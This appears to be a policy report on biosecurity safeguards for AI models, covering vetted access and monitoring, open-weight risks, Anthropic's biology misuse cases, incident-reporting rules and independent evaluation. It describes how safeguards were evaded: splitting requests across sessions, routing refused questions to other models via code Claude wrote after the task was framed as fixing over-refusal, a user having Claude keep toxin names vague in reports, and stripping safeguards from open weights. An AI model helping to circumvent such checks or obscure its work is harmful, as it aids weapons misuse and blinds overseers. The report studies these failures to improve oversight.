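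OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes another layer on the company's general models, always-on monitors that block answers that look unsafe. OpenAI left this blocking out of Rosalind 5.5 and does not explain why in the card. It may have wanted to avoid the false alarms that such filters caused in BioSecBench-Refusal. But OpenAI combines vetting with blocking in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking output associated with weapons.

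Without blocking, OpenAI can investigate only after someone who should never have had access has received an answer. That may be soon enough to stop a project that needs weeks of help, but it is too late if a single answer can do the damage.

OpenAI's ability to investigate also varies by customer. According to the card, the review process depends on how the customer uses the model and what information OpenAI has. OpenAI's help page lists an option called Zero Data Retention, which is not turned on automatically when a customer is approved for Rosalind. If some Rosalind customers have it, OpenAI may have few or no conversations to review. A safety report should state whether any customers have this option and how monitoring works for them.

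### What changed in version 6

OpenAI relies more on the model's own refusals in GPT-Rosalind-6 than it did in version 5.5. Version 5.5 refused only 1.8% of the questions on OpenAI's biorisk knowledge test, Infobae reports, and version 6 refused about five times as many. Infobae's headline describes version 6 as answering more risky questions, which is true compared with GPT-6 Astra but not, on this test, compared with version 5.5.

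Version 6 refuses less than Astra even though the two share weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company trained Astra so that OpenAI can make it refuse more for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Version 6 may use a similar control to refuse less. If so, the public model and the vetted one differ by a setting, and OpenAI should explain who can change that setting and how it would notice an account with the wrong setting.

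For version 6, OpenAI also requires customers to have a qualified person review the model's results before they inform an experiment, a publication or an important decision. The June card did not list this requirement. The review should catch honest mistakes, but it gives little protection against malicious users, who can skip it. The eligibility rules stayed the same, though the model is now more dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI treats version 6 as Critical in that field, as it does Astra, while it judged version 5.5 no more capable there than GPT-5.5.

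The most important question about version 6 is whether OpenAI added real-time blocking. In June, the company described the model's refusals under the heading "Model-level boundaries". Its October addendum uses the heading "Model behavior and system safeguards", which suggests that some protection now exists around the model as well. But a system-level safeguard can also be an alert that someone reads later, so the heading doesn't show whether answers are blocked in real time. A reader comparing the two versions should look for an explicit statement of what, if anything, stops an answer before the user sees it.

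Version 5.5 is still available, but in two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Research tier for frontier biology, which also includes version 6, and a Discovery tier for everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. Discovery customers use version 5.5 with different safeguards and stricter monitoring, and need a further review to move up to Research. The name "GPT-Rosalind-5.5" therefore no longer identifies which safeguards a customer has. It makes sense to monitor customers more closely if they have passed fewer checks, but OpenAI doesn't explain on the help page what the stricter monitoring involves, and it doesn't mention the tiers in the June card.

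### Access claims without figures

In the June card, OpenAI describes six tests of dangerous capabilities and gives the number of questions for some of them, but it offers no comparable evidence about access. The table lists its access claims, with the human review required for version 6 added at the end. Each is only described, with no number or test to support it.

| OpenAI's claim | Figures that would let a reader judge it |
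|---|---|
| It reviews each applicant's mission, intended use, governance and ability to control access | Applications, approvals and rejections, with the main reasons for rejection |
| It verifies businesses and screens them for compliance | How many applicants failed each check, and results of test applications |
| It gives government bodies access only for approved work such as biodefence | Number of bodies approved, by country and purpose |
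| Customers limit access to authorised users and guard against insiders | Users per organisation, and how often OpenAI checked the customer's controls |
| The model refuses malicious requests that would help with a weapon | Refusal rate on severe requests, tested in the customers' configuration |
| It monitors for misuse, with specialist review in some cases | Alerts, human reviews, and time from the first suspicious request to detection |
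| It can restrict or revoke access | Restrictions and revocations, with reasons and the time each took |
| Its internal Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient | The criteria the group used and any disagreements |
| Qualified people review version 6's results before acting on them | Share of customers whose review records OpenAI has inspected |

The 1.8% refusal rate comes from a test of knowledge, so it doesn't fill the gap in the fifth row. A model could answer nearly all of the test's questions and still refuse every openly malicious request.

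Some of these figures would be ambiguous. If OpenAI rejected 5% of applicants, it might be approving almost anyone, or the application form might be deterring unsuitable organisations. The reasons for rejection would help show which, because 40 rejections for missing paperwork are much less reassuring than 40 for false identities. Zero revocations could mean that no customer misused the model or that OpenAI failed to detect misuse.

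OpenAI vets organisations, but individuals use the model, so the number of users matters. If 200 laboratories each fill 30 seats and one user in 10,000 would misuse the model, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of the 6,000 users would do so, even if every laboratory is what it claims to be. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate risk because they can get around verification and monitoring. A customer may also lose track of who has access. OpenAI warns administrators that a person denied the model under one role can still get it through another.

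OpenAI can measure time to detection only for misuse it has found, so the measure is biased. A median of two hours would look excellent even if half of all misuse went undetected.

Publishing these counts would give an attacker little help, and OpenAI could do it without naming customers. If a count is so small that readers could guess which customers it includes, such as the number of government bodies in one country, OpenAI could publish a range instead.

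### How an outsider could check vetting and monitoring

An assessor could test the vetting by applying for access under invented identities. A few senior people at OpenAI would have to agree to this, but the staff who review applications shouldn't know about it. Some applicants could have a convincing website but no laboratory, and others could have a plausible laboratory but an unsuitable project. If OpenAI rejected all 30 of 30 false applications, the true rate at which it approves such applicants would probably be below 10%, by the rule of three. The assessor should also recruit some small, genuine laboratories to apply, because a company that rejected everyone would pass the first part of the test. If OpenAI approved a false applicant, the assessor would withdraw the application before anyone activated the account.

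The assessor could test the monitoring by using an approved account to send requests designed to raise an alarm without producing dangerous answers, and timing OpenAI's response. This removes the bias in the detection figures, because the assessor knows how many requests there were to find. If the assessor sent 20 requests and OpenAI found them all, OpenAI's true miss rate for requests of that kind would probably be below 14%, though a careful insider might be harder to spot.

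Records can show whether OpenAI follows its own rules. The assessor should draw files at random from complete lists of approvals, rejections, alerts and revocations, rather than accept a selection from the company. For each approval, they would check the file for evidence on every criterion in the card. If they found no gaps in 60 approval files, then probably fewer than about 5% of all approvals have gaps. They could also compare the accounts that used the model with each customer's list of authorised people.

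These files may contain customers' unpublished research, so the assessor would have to keep them confidential and publish only counts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research see training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions. Apollo tests whether models secretly work against their developers, and the agreement doesn't cover who gets access to Rosalind. But a company that lets outsiders see those records would find it hard to argue that its vetting files are too sensitive for any outsider to read.

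### Removing dangerous data from an open model

Neither vetting users nor running a filter on the developer's servers can protect a model that anyone can download. Evo 2's developers published its weights, so they tried to keep a dangerous ability out of the model by excluding the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from its training data.

A chatbot that refuses a question may still be able to answer it if someone removes the refusal. A DNA model learns patterns from the sequences in its training data, so leaving human viruses out of that data leaves much less hidden ability to uncover. Evo 2's developers reported that the model did perform poorly on these viruses, but Chan and colleagues report that outside researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further.

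Data exclusion protects against someone who uses the model as downloaded, but less well against someone with the skill to retrain it. It also leaves scientists who study human viruses to develop vaccines with a weaker tool. In the safety report, the developer should state what it excluded, how it searched for sequences it had missed, and how the finished model performed on the excluded material and on related legitimate research. The developer should also state whether anyone tried to restore the lost ability and roughly how much effort that took, without describing the method.

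Developers have tried other protections that are meant to keep working after a model is downloaded. They can train a model to forget hazardous knowledge (called unlearning), or alter the weights so that further training restores less of it. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of open-weight models, considers tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but doubts that anyone will fully achieve them. She adds that closed models are not tamper-proof either.

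### Open tools and open chatbots

The count of 1,107 biological AI tools comes from a risk index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the leading tools the index classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The analysis found no correlation between how useful a tool could be for misuse and how easy it was to get.

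The missing correlation is the more worrying result. If developers generally weighed the danger before releasing a tool, the more dangerous tools should be harder to obtain. The 61.5% figure is less reliable because it appears to represent eight tools out of 13, so reclassifying two or three could change it considerably. It also doesn't show how many tools have safeguards. Evo 2 is open but has a safeguard, so a survey of safeguards would need to examine how each developer chose its training data as well as how it released the tool.

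RAND found in 2026 that the open-weight language models it tested were about as capable as leading closed models, and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. A refusal rate for an open-weight model, such as GPT-oss 120B's on BioTIER, therefore applies only to the copy the developer published, and a modified copy might refuse almost nothing. The developer should publish capability results for a version without safeguards, because a determined attacker would use that version.

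Guerra also cautions that an attacker who got information from a model would still have to obtain materials and then make, test and release the agent. RAND's finding is strong evidence that refusals won't hold in an open model, but much weaker evidence about how likely an attack is.

### Inspection and recall

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and repeat the developer's tests on exactly the same version, even years later. They can also make a safeguards-off variant themselves instead of asking the developer for one. Researchers tested Evo 2's data exclusion without needing anyone's permission. By contrast, an outsider can't properly test Rosalind's vetting unless OpenAI cooperates, and OpenAI could change its procedures soon after the test.

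On the other hand, OpenAI can cut off a Rosalind customer it finds misusing the model, and it can change the safeguards for everyone if a test reveals a weakness. Evo 2's developers could do neither for copies that people had already downloaded. They could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

The two kinds of release therefore need evidence at different times. The developer of an open model has to do its most demanding tests before release, including attempts to remove its own safeguards, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards. A developer that vets its customers can start with a small group and expand as evidence comes in, but it has to keep publishing that evidence. OpenAI made Rosalind available worldwide in September without adding figures on access to the June card.

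### The case for openness

Researchers have good reasons to want open models. A laboratory can run one on its own computers and keep patient data or unpublished results on site. It can also name the exact version it used so that others can reproduce the work, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model. And the laboratory doesn't depend on a company's prices or eligibility rules. OpenAI began charging for Rosalind in October, and a university laboratory in Kenya can't join the free academic plan.

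Open weights also help safety research. People building tamper-resistant safeguards need models whose weights they can modify, and they learn more if other teams can attack the same model. Any developer considering data exclusion can use the finding that Evo 2's was incomplete.

Developers can also argue that one more open model adds little danger if similar ones are already available. This is convincing for a model no more capable than its open competitors, but not for one that is clearly better at tasks an attacker would need. To provide evidence on this, developers can test the new model against the best open models, with the safeguards removed from all of them, and include the results in the safety report. The argument becomes weaker if developers use it repeatedly, since small increases in the capability of open models can add up to a large one.

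Guerra favours managed access, under which scientists with a legitimate need get the most powerful tools and data. She points to human genome data, which researchers can already obtain under rules that protect privacy. A developer could publish a model trained without data on human viruses and offer the full version to vetted laboratories. That would serve most researchers well, but those who study human viruses would still depend on the developer's judgement of who is legitimate.

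RAND's wider plan also includes protections that don't depend on the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These matter most for open weights, because a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used. Suppliers need to keep testing their screening, since models in ABC-Bench were good at getting sequences past it.

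## Misuse reports and incident reporting after release

Tests before release measure what a model can do and what it refuses, but developers learn only after release who uses it, what those people want, and what they do after a refusal. Two kinds of document record this. In a misuse report, a company describes accounts it caught breaking its rules. In an incident report, a company, hospital or patient tells an authority about harm, or about a failure that could have caused it.

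Real users also do things that testers may not try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking case in which Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user split the work into small pieces over several sessions. In a biology case, an operator sent the questions Claude refused to another company's model. A refusal test that sends single prompts to a single model would have missed both patterns.

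### The events nobody counts

A company can count only the events it notices. Suppose 40 people report in a year that an assistant missed an emergency. If one in ten such events reaches the company, there were 400, and if one in a thousand does, there were 40,000. Even the true number is hard to judge without knowing how many users had an emergency, which developers rarely know. Missing 400 emergencies would be a terrible record out of 4,000 but an excellent one out of four million. A rise in reports could come from more harm, more users or an easier reporting form.

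Counts of misuse are also biased, because the people who hide it best are the least likely to be counted. Anthropic similarly writes that openly stated malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated user.

A developer could estimate how much misuse it missed by comparing the results of two detection methods. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and checking how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose a classifier finds 50 accounts misusing a model, investigators working separately find 40, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The classifier found half of the investigators' 40, so it probably finds about half of all such accounts, which puts the total at about 100. The two methods together found 70, leaving about 30 that neither found. This assumes that accounts missed by one method are no more likely to be missed by the other.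 Users who are good at hiding will tend to escape both, so the true total is probably higher.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five case studies of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. The cases are part of a wider account of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic chose them as notable rather than typical examples. None involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

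The longest case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed research on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that they were civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The company banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and warned governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days. Claude later wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator had presented the task as a fix for over-refusal.

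In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers confined this work to two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimates these models gave limited help, mainly clerical support with data analysis and study design.

In the third case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

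The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher was looking for painkillers and other medicines but built a tool that could also have produced paralysing compounds. The other researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Most of this work got past the classifiers, which Anthropic had designed to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

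Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these researchers intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It describes most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and some as having notable dual-use potential. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* presents all 35 as potentially concerning, which is more than Anthropic claimed. Readers can't calculate a rate because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it searched or how many of the efforts worried it.

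### What a reader could check

Outsiders can confirm almost nothing in these case studies. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying working scientists could expose them to harm, which is a fair reason. It also says it withheld the names of the specific biological agents, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* repeats this. But Anthropic names chikungunya, so it withheld the agents' names only in some cases.

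Susan Monarez, an outside microbiologist, reviewed the text before publication, according to Khaama Press' *Anthropic Blocks Suspected Attempts to Use AI for Biological Weapons Research*. Her review is a useful check on the scientific reasoning, but the outlet doesn't mention whether she also saw the account records, which she would have needed to check the facts.

Readers can still compare Anthropic's claims with the details it reports. In its chapter on conventional weapons, the company says "disrupted" means it banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". The bans in the chikungunya case clearly didn't shut down the whole operation. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, so a count of accounts banned for biological misuse might or might not include them, depending on who counted.

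Anthropic also concludes from the first two cases that its classifiers reliably guard the subjects they cover, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The first case came to light because the classifier blocked a request, and a similar request that the classifier missed might never have prompted an investigation. The bird flu case is better evidence, because the researcher spent weeks working with weak models when much stronger ones existed.

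*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's main conclusion about the cases. The company regards them as evidence that researchers linked to certain states routinely get around its access rules, not as a sign that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer. Five selected cases can't establish how common this is, but one platform alone had dozens of scientists as customers, which makes "routinely" plausible.

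Anthropic argues that developers should offer advanced biology only through vetted access and keep enough data to detect misuse. The chikungunya case supports the recommendation to keep data, because the platform used a service that did not retain conversations. OpenAI would have the same problem with any GPT-Rosalind customer that has Zero Data Retention.

OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports, but these mainly cover hacking, influence operations and fraud. Neither appears to have published a comparable set of biological cases, though they may share such cases privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It notes that details of how the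 companies use the agreement are unclear. Private sharing may help them stop an attacker who moves from one model to another, but the public can't tell whether that happens.

### How device problems reach the FDA

Medicine has had mandatory incident reporting for decades. Under the FDA's medical device reporting rule, a manufacturer must file a report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It usually has 30 calendar days to report, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

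Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report device-related deaths and serious injuries. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme.

The FDA publishes these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency warns that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm. It also warns against calculating rates from the database, because many events go unreported and the number of times each device was used is unknown. MAUDE therefore has the same two gaps as a company's misuse report, though anyone can read the individual entries.

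The entries often contain little information about the AI's role. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25.2%) potentially involved the AI, while 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. For example, if a hospital reports only that a scan missed a tumour, readers can't tell whether the algorithm, the scanner or its operator was at fault.

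### A patient outside the system

Most general assistants fall outside the FDA's device rules because their makers don't present them as medical devices. A patient can still voluntarily report an event involving a chatbot to the FDA, but if the chatbot isn't a device, its developer has no duty under those rules to investigate or report the event.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, which is toxic over time, in place of table salt. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, then began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks.

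His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had suggested bromide for eating or for another use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

OpenAI might have been able to find the original conversation, but the device rules did not require the hospital to tell OpenAI about the case. The public knows about it because three doctors wrote it up for a journal. Journals look for unusual cases, and bromide poisoning is now very rare. A patient whose asthma got worse because a chatbot told them to wait would be much less likely to appear in a journal.

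### Definitions and deadlines

California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules for general-purpose AI. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The table compares the rules in California, New York and the EU with those for medical devices.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Who receives the report | Deadline |
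|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
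| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same events | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay. Under the Code of Practice: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
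| EU medical device rules | A device problem that led, or might lead, to death, serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat |
| FDA device rules, for manufacturers | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to; a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 working days in urgent cases |

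Device makers have to report some near misses, but AI developers in California mostly do not. This is because three of the four kinds of incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) count only if harm has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the same exception from the New York law.

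New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can start earlier, when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, as Infobae explains. A company therefore can't wait for its internal investigation to finish before reporting. The 24-hour warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

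In both states, members of the public can also report a suspected incident. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to California's online portal for these reports. California must review reports from developers, but it *may* choose whether to review those from the public. The law specifies that a report include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it does not require the number of people exposed.

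The public will learn little from the California system, whereas MAUDE lets a reader look up a named device. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the legal site Counsel Stack, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary.

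### Two test cases

Suppose a woman with worsening asthma asks a general AI assistant what to do. It advises her to see a doctor within 48 hours, and she dies that night. The developer would not have to report her death under SB 53, because a single death from bad medical advice is neither a catastrophic risk nor a loss of control. New York's definitions appear to exclude it too.

In the European Union, her death would probably count as a serious incident, and a developer that had signed the Code would have ten days to report it. The ten days start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, and her family may not know that she used it. The FDA's rules would apply only if the assistant were a medical device. If an authorised triage program had given the same advice, its manufacturer would generally have 30 days to report the death.

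If a neighbour had called an ambulance in time and the patient had recovered fully, the rules for general-purpose models probably wouldn't require a report. The medical device rules might still require the triage program's maker to report a malfunction. They are the better model because that report could help prevent a later death.

In the second case, a scientist at an approved laboratory asks a biology model for help that the developer prohibits because it could make a virus more dangerous. The model refuses twice and answers the third time. Monitoring detects the exchange a day later, the developer suspends the account, and nobody is hurt.

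None of the rules in the table clearly requires a report. The model was not out of control, it did not deceive its developer, and no harm followed. The 24-hour rules may not apply either, because they cover only a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent danger, and on a plain reading this event isn't one. A regulator might interpret the rule more broadly if the scientist seemed close to releasing something, and any responsible developer would call the police anyway. But a developer that closed the account and told nobody would probably have complied with all five sets of rules.

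The same reasoning suggests that these rules did not require Anthropic to report its five biology cases. Its disclosure was voluntary, so a company that found similar cases and did not disclose them would look safer to the public than Anthropic does.

### What to promise before release

A developer can close many of these gaps by committing to reporting rules in its safety report, before it knows which incidents will make it look bad. It should define an incident more broadly than the law does and include near misses. For a health assistant, an incident could be any advice that seriously understated the urgency of an emergency, even if the patient was unharmed. For a biology model, it could be any prohibited help that reached a user. The developer should also define what it means by "disrupted" and record the reason for each ban.

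Patients, relatives, clinicians and researchers should be able to report a problem without an account. The form should let them attach the conversation or, if it is the patient's own, give the developer permission to retrieve it. The doctors in the bromide case had no record of what ChatGPT had told their patient. Everyone who files a report should get a reference number and later be told the outcome. SB 53 already requires a developer to publish a way to contact it, but a general contact address doesn't guarantee that anyone with medical training will read the message.

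The developer could apply the strictest existing deadlines to all its incidents, wherever they happen. It would warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of finding an imminent danger, even if nobody had been hurt. It would report a death within 72 hours, which is New York's limit for critical safety incidents. It also needs a deadline for telling the public. Anthropic detected the chikungunya request in May and published the case in September. A delay can protect an investigation, but a developer could promise to publish a short notice within 90 days or explain why it needs longer.

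Every published count needs a denominator. A developer reporting misuse should state how many accounts it monitored, how many it could not monitor because it kept no data, how many alerts staff reviewed, and how many they confirmed. It should also report how many banned users it later found using the model again. Readers could then tell whether Anthropic's 35 research efforts were found among a hundred accounts or a hundred thousand.

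A developer can estimate the rate of serious errors in health advice from a random sample of conversations, but not from voluntary reports. If clinicians reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen health conversations and found serious errors in 20, the true rate would probably be between 0.12% and 0.31%. The developer would need users' consent or strong privacy protection, and clinicians might miss an error if the patient had left out an important fact. But the developer could repeat the review every few months to see whether the rate was changing.

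Developers should also use incidents to correct the safety report itself. OpenAI has already corrected a benchmark score in a published card, and refusal rates can change within weeks of a release. If a reseller gets past a developer's access checks, the developer should revise its claim about those checks, date the revision and keep the old wording available so that readers who relied on it can see what changed.

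A developer can easily drop a promise made in one system card from the next. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its published safety framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Commitments on catastrophic misuse would therefore carry more legal weight in the framework than in the card. The framework's required contents concern only catastrophic risk, so a commitment to report missed emergencies might not get the same protection.

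## Independent assessment and audit

Unless someone outside the company has checked, readers have only the developer's word that it reported its results accurately and kept its promises. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what such a check involves, because SecureBio published the test dates and model versions along with the scores.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model only four days later, on 17 November. SecureBio published its report on 2 December, so people had been using the model for 15 days before they could read the assessment.

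The versions shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. Some had the full production safeguards. Others had the biology classifiers turned off, which left only the model's trained refusals. A "railfree" variant had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests, agent tasks and refusal test (BioTIER), and its virologists also questioned the model by hand.

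The most important finding came from the task in which an agent tries to get a DNA sequence past the checks that suppliers run on orders:

| Variant | Biology classifiers | Trained refusals | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production versions (three configurations) | On | On | 100% |
| Early classifiers-off variant | Off | On | 2.1% |
| Updated classifiers-off variant | Off | On | 100% |
| Railfree variant | Off | Removed | 0% |

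With classifiers off, earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra refused every request on this task. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra helped with nearly all of them. In some cases it first swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one, but SecureBio points out that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

Classifiers blocked every one of these requests in the production versions, so a tester who saw only those versions would have reported a perfect score. The fault was in the layer behind the classifiers, which matters if someone finds a jailbreak that gets past them or if the developer turns them off for vetted customers. OpenAI had already released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking.

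### What the retest proves

The updated variant's 100% result shows that OpenAI's change worked on this task. Early access helped because SecureBio could report the fault 18 days before the release, while OpenAI still had time to fix it. SecureBio did not run BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol until after OpenAI had released that model to a limited group. It refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts.

The retest doesn't show how far the repair extends. OpenAI knew which task the model had failed, so it could have trained the model to refuse anything that mentions DNA screening. A model repaired that way might still help with other dangerous tasks, and it might refuse to help a supplier improve its screening. To find out, testers would need related tasks that OpenAI has never seen, along with harmless ones on the same subject. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex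 Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, says more generally that it is very hard to be sure a result holds outside the test settings.

A safety report should also state how OpenAI fixed the problem. OpenAI may have retrained the model, or it may only have changed a setting or a standing instruction. The difference matters because a setting, though quick to change, is also easy to change back by mistake.

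Even for this one task, the 100% refusal rate has a margin of error. The early variant's 2.1% would match one refusal in 48 attempts. If SecureBio also made 48 attempts on the updated variant, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 6%. OpenAI describes a more convincing retest for GPT-6 Astra, in which it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and then added new rounds of automated attacks. Rerunning the old attacks shows whether earlier fixes still work, and adding new ones can reveal some of what those fixes missed.

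### AEF-1 and SecureBio's own rules

SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio is a member of the forum, an association of outside evaluators, and helped write the standard. The table lists how SecureBio applies it, with questions a reader could still ask. The rules on held-out tasks are SecureBio's own addition.

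| Subject | SecureBio's rule | What a reader could still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It requests near-final versions and versions without safeguards, lists what it received, and reports if this was not enough | What did it request and not get? |
| Funding | It asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses whether they did, and never accepts money that depends on the result | How much of its income comes from companies it tests? |
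| Autonomy | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports | Did a short testing period limit the choice of methods? |
| Redaction | The developer may identify confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings | Who decides whether a passage is confidential or merely embarrassing? |
| Held-out tasks | It shares some tasks with nobody and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest | Did the two scores differ? |

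If a model does much better on tasks that outsiders have seen than on equally hard private ones, it has probably learned some of the answers. SecureBio also puts unusual marker text in its files so it can search for leaked copies. It gives developers summary scores without solutions, which makes it harder to train a model on particular tasks.

SecureBio decides for itself which hazardous details to withhold, and states whether the omission affects its conclusions. METR (2026) had less control over its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which begins by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. OpenAI may have changed nothing, but readers can't tell whether it used the review to protect secrets or to soften a finding.

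*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 makes evaluators look more independent than they are. The standard's employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, once consulted for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

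A revised standard could close most of these gaps by requiring a waiting period between working for a developer and evaluating it, and by making large donors disclose their holdings. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer.

### Money and access

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR runs on donations, but AI companies have given it free access to their models. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get the next model, and its staff know this as they write. Neither a ban on payment nor disclosure removes this pressure, though disclosure makes readers aware of it.

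Direct payment adds a second pressure. Anthropic has chosen Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company, and will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and this arrangement conflicts with that condition. Accenture may do careful work, but if its relationship with Anthropic soured, it could lose that other business as well as the evaluation fee.

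Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, so an audit can be useful even when the company under review pays for it. But regulators supervise those accountants and can ban them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar oversight body for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also proposes standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

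Another proposal, published in Tech Policy Press, is that AI companies pool money in a common assessment fund, with the first contributions coming from the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company. But the forum's members are AI companies, so the fund would need independent managers. Evaluators would still need each developer's permission to test its model. A long contract could reduce that problem by guaranteeing access to the developer's next several models before the evaluator publishes anything about the first.

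### Repeating a test and inspecting records

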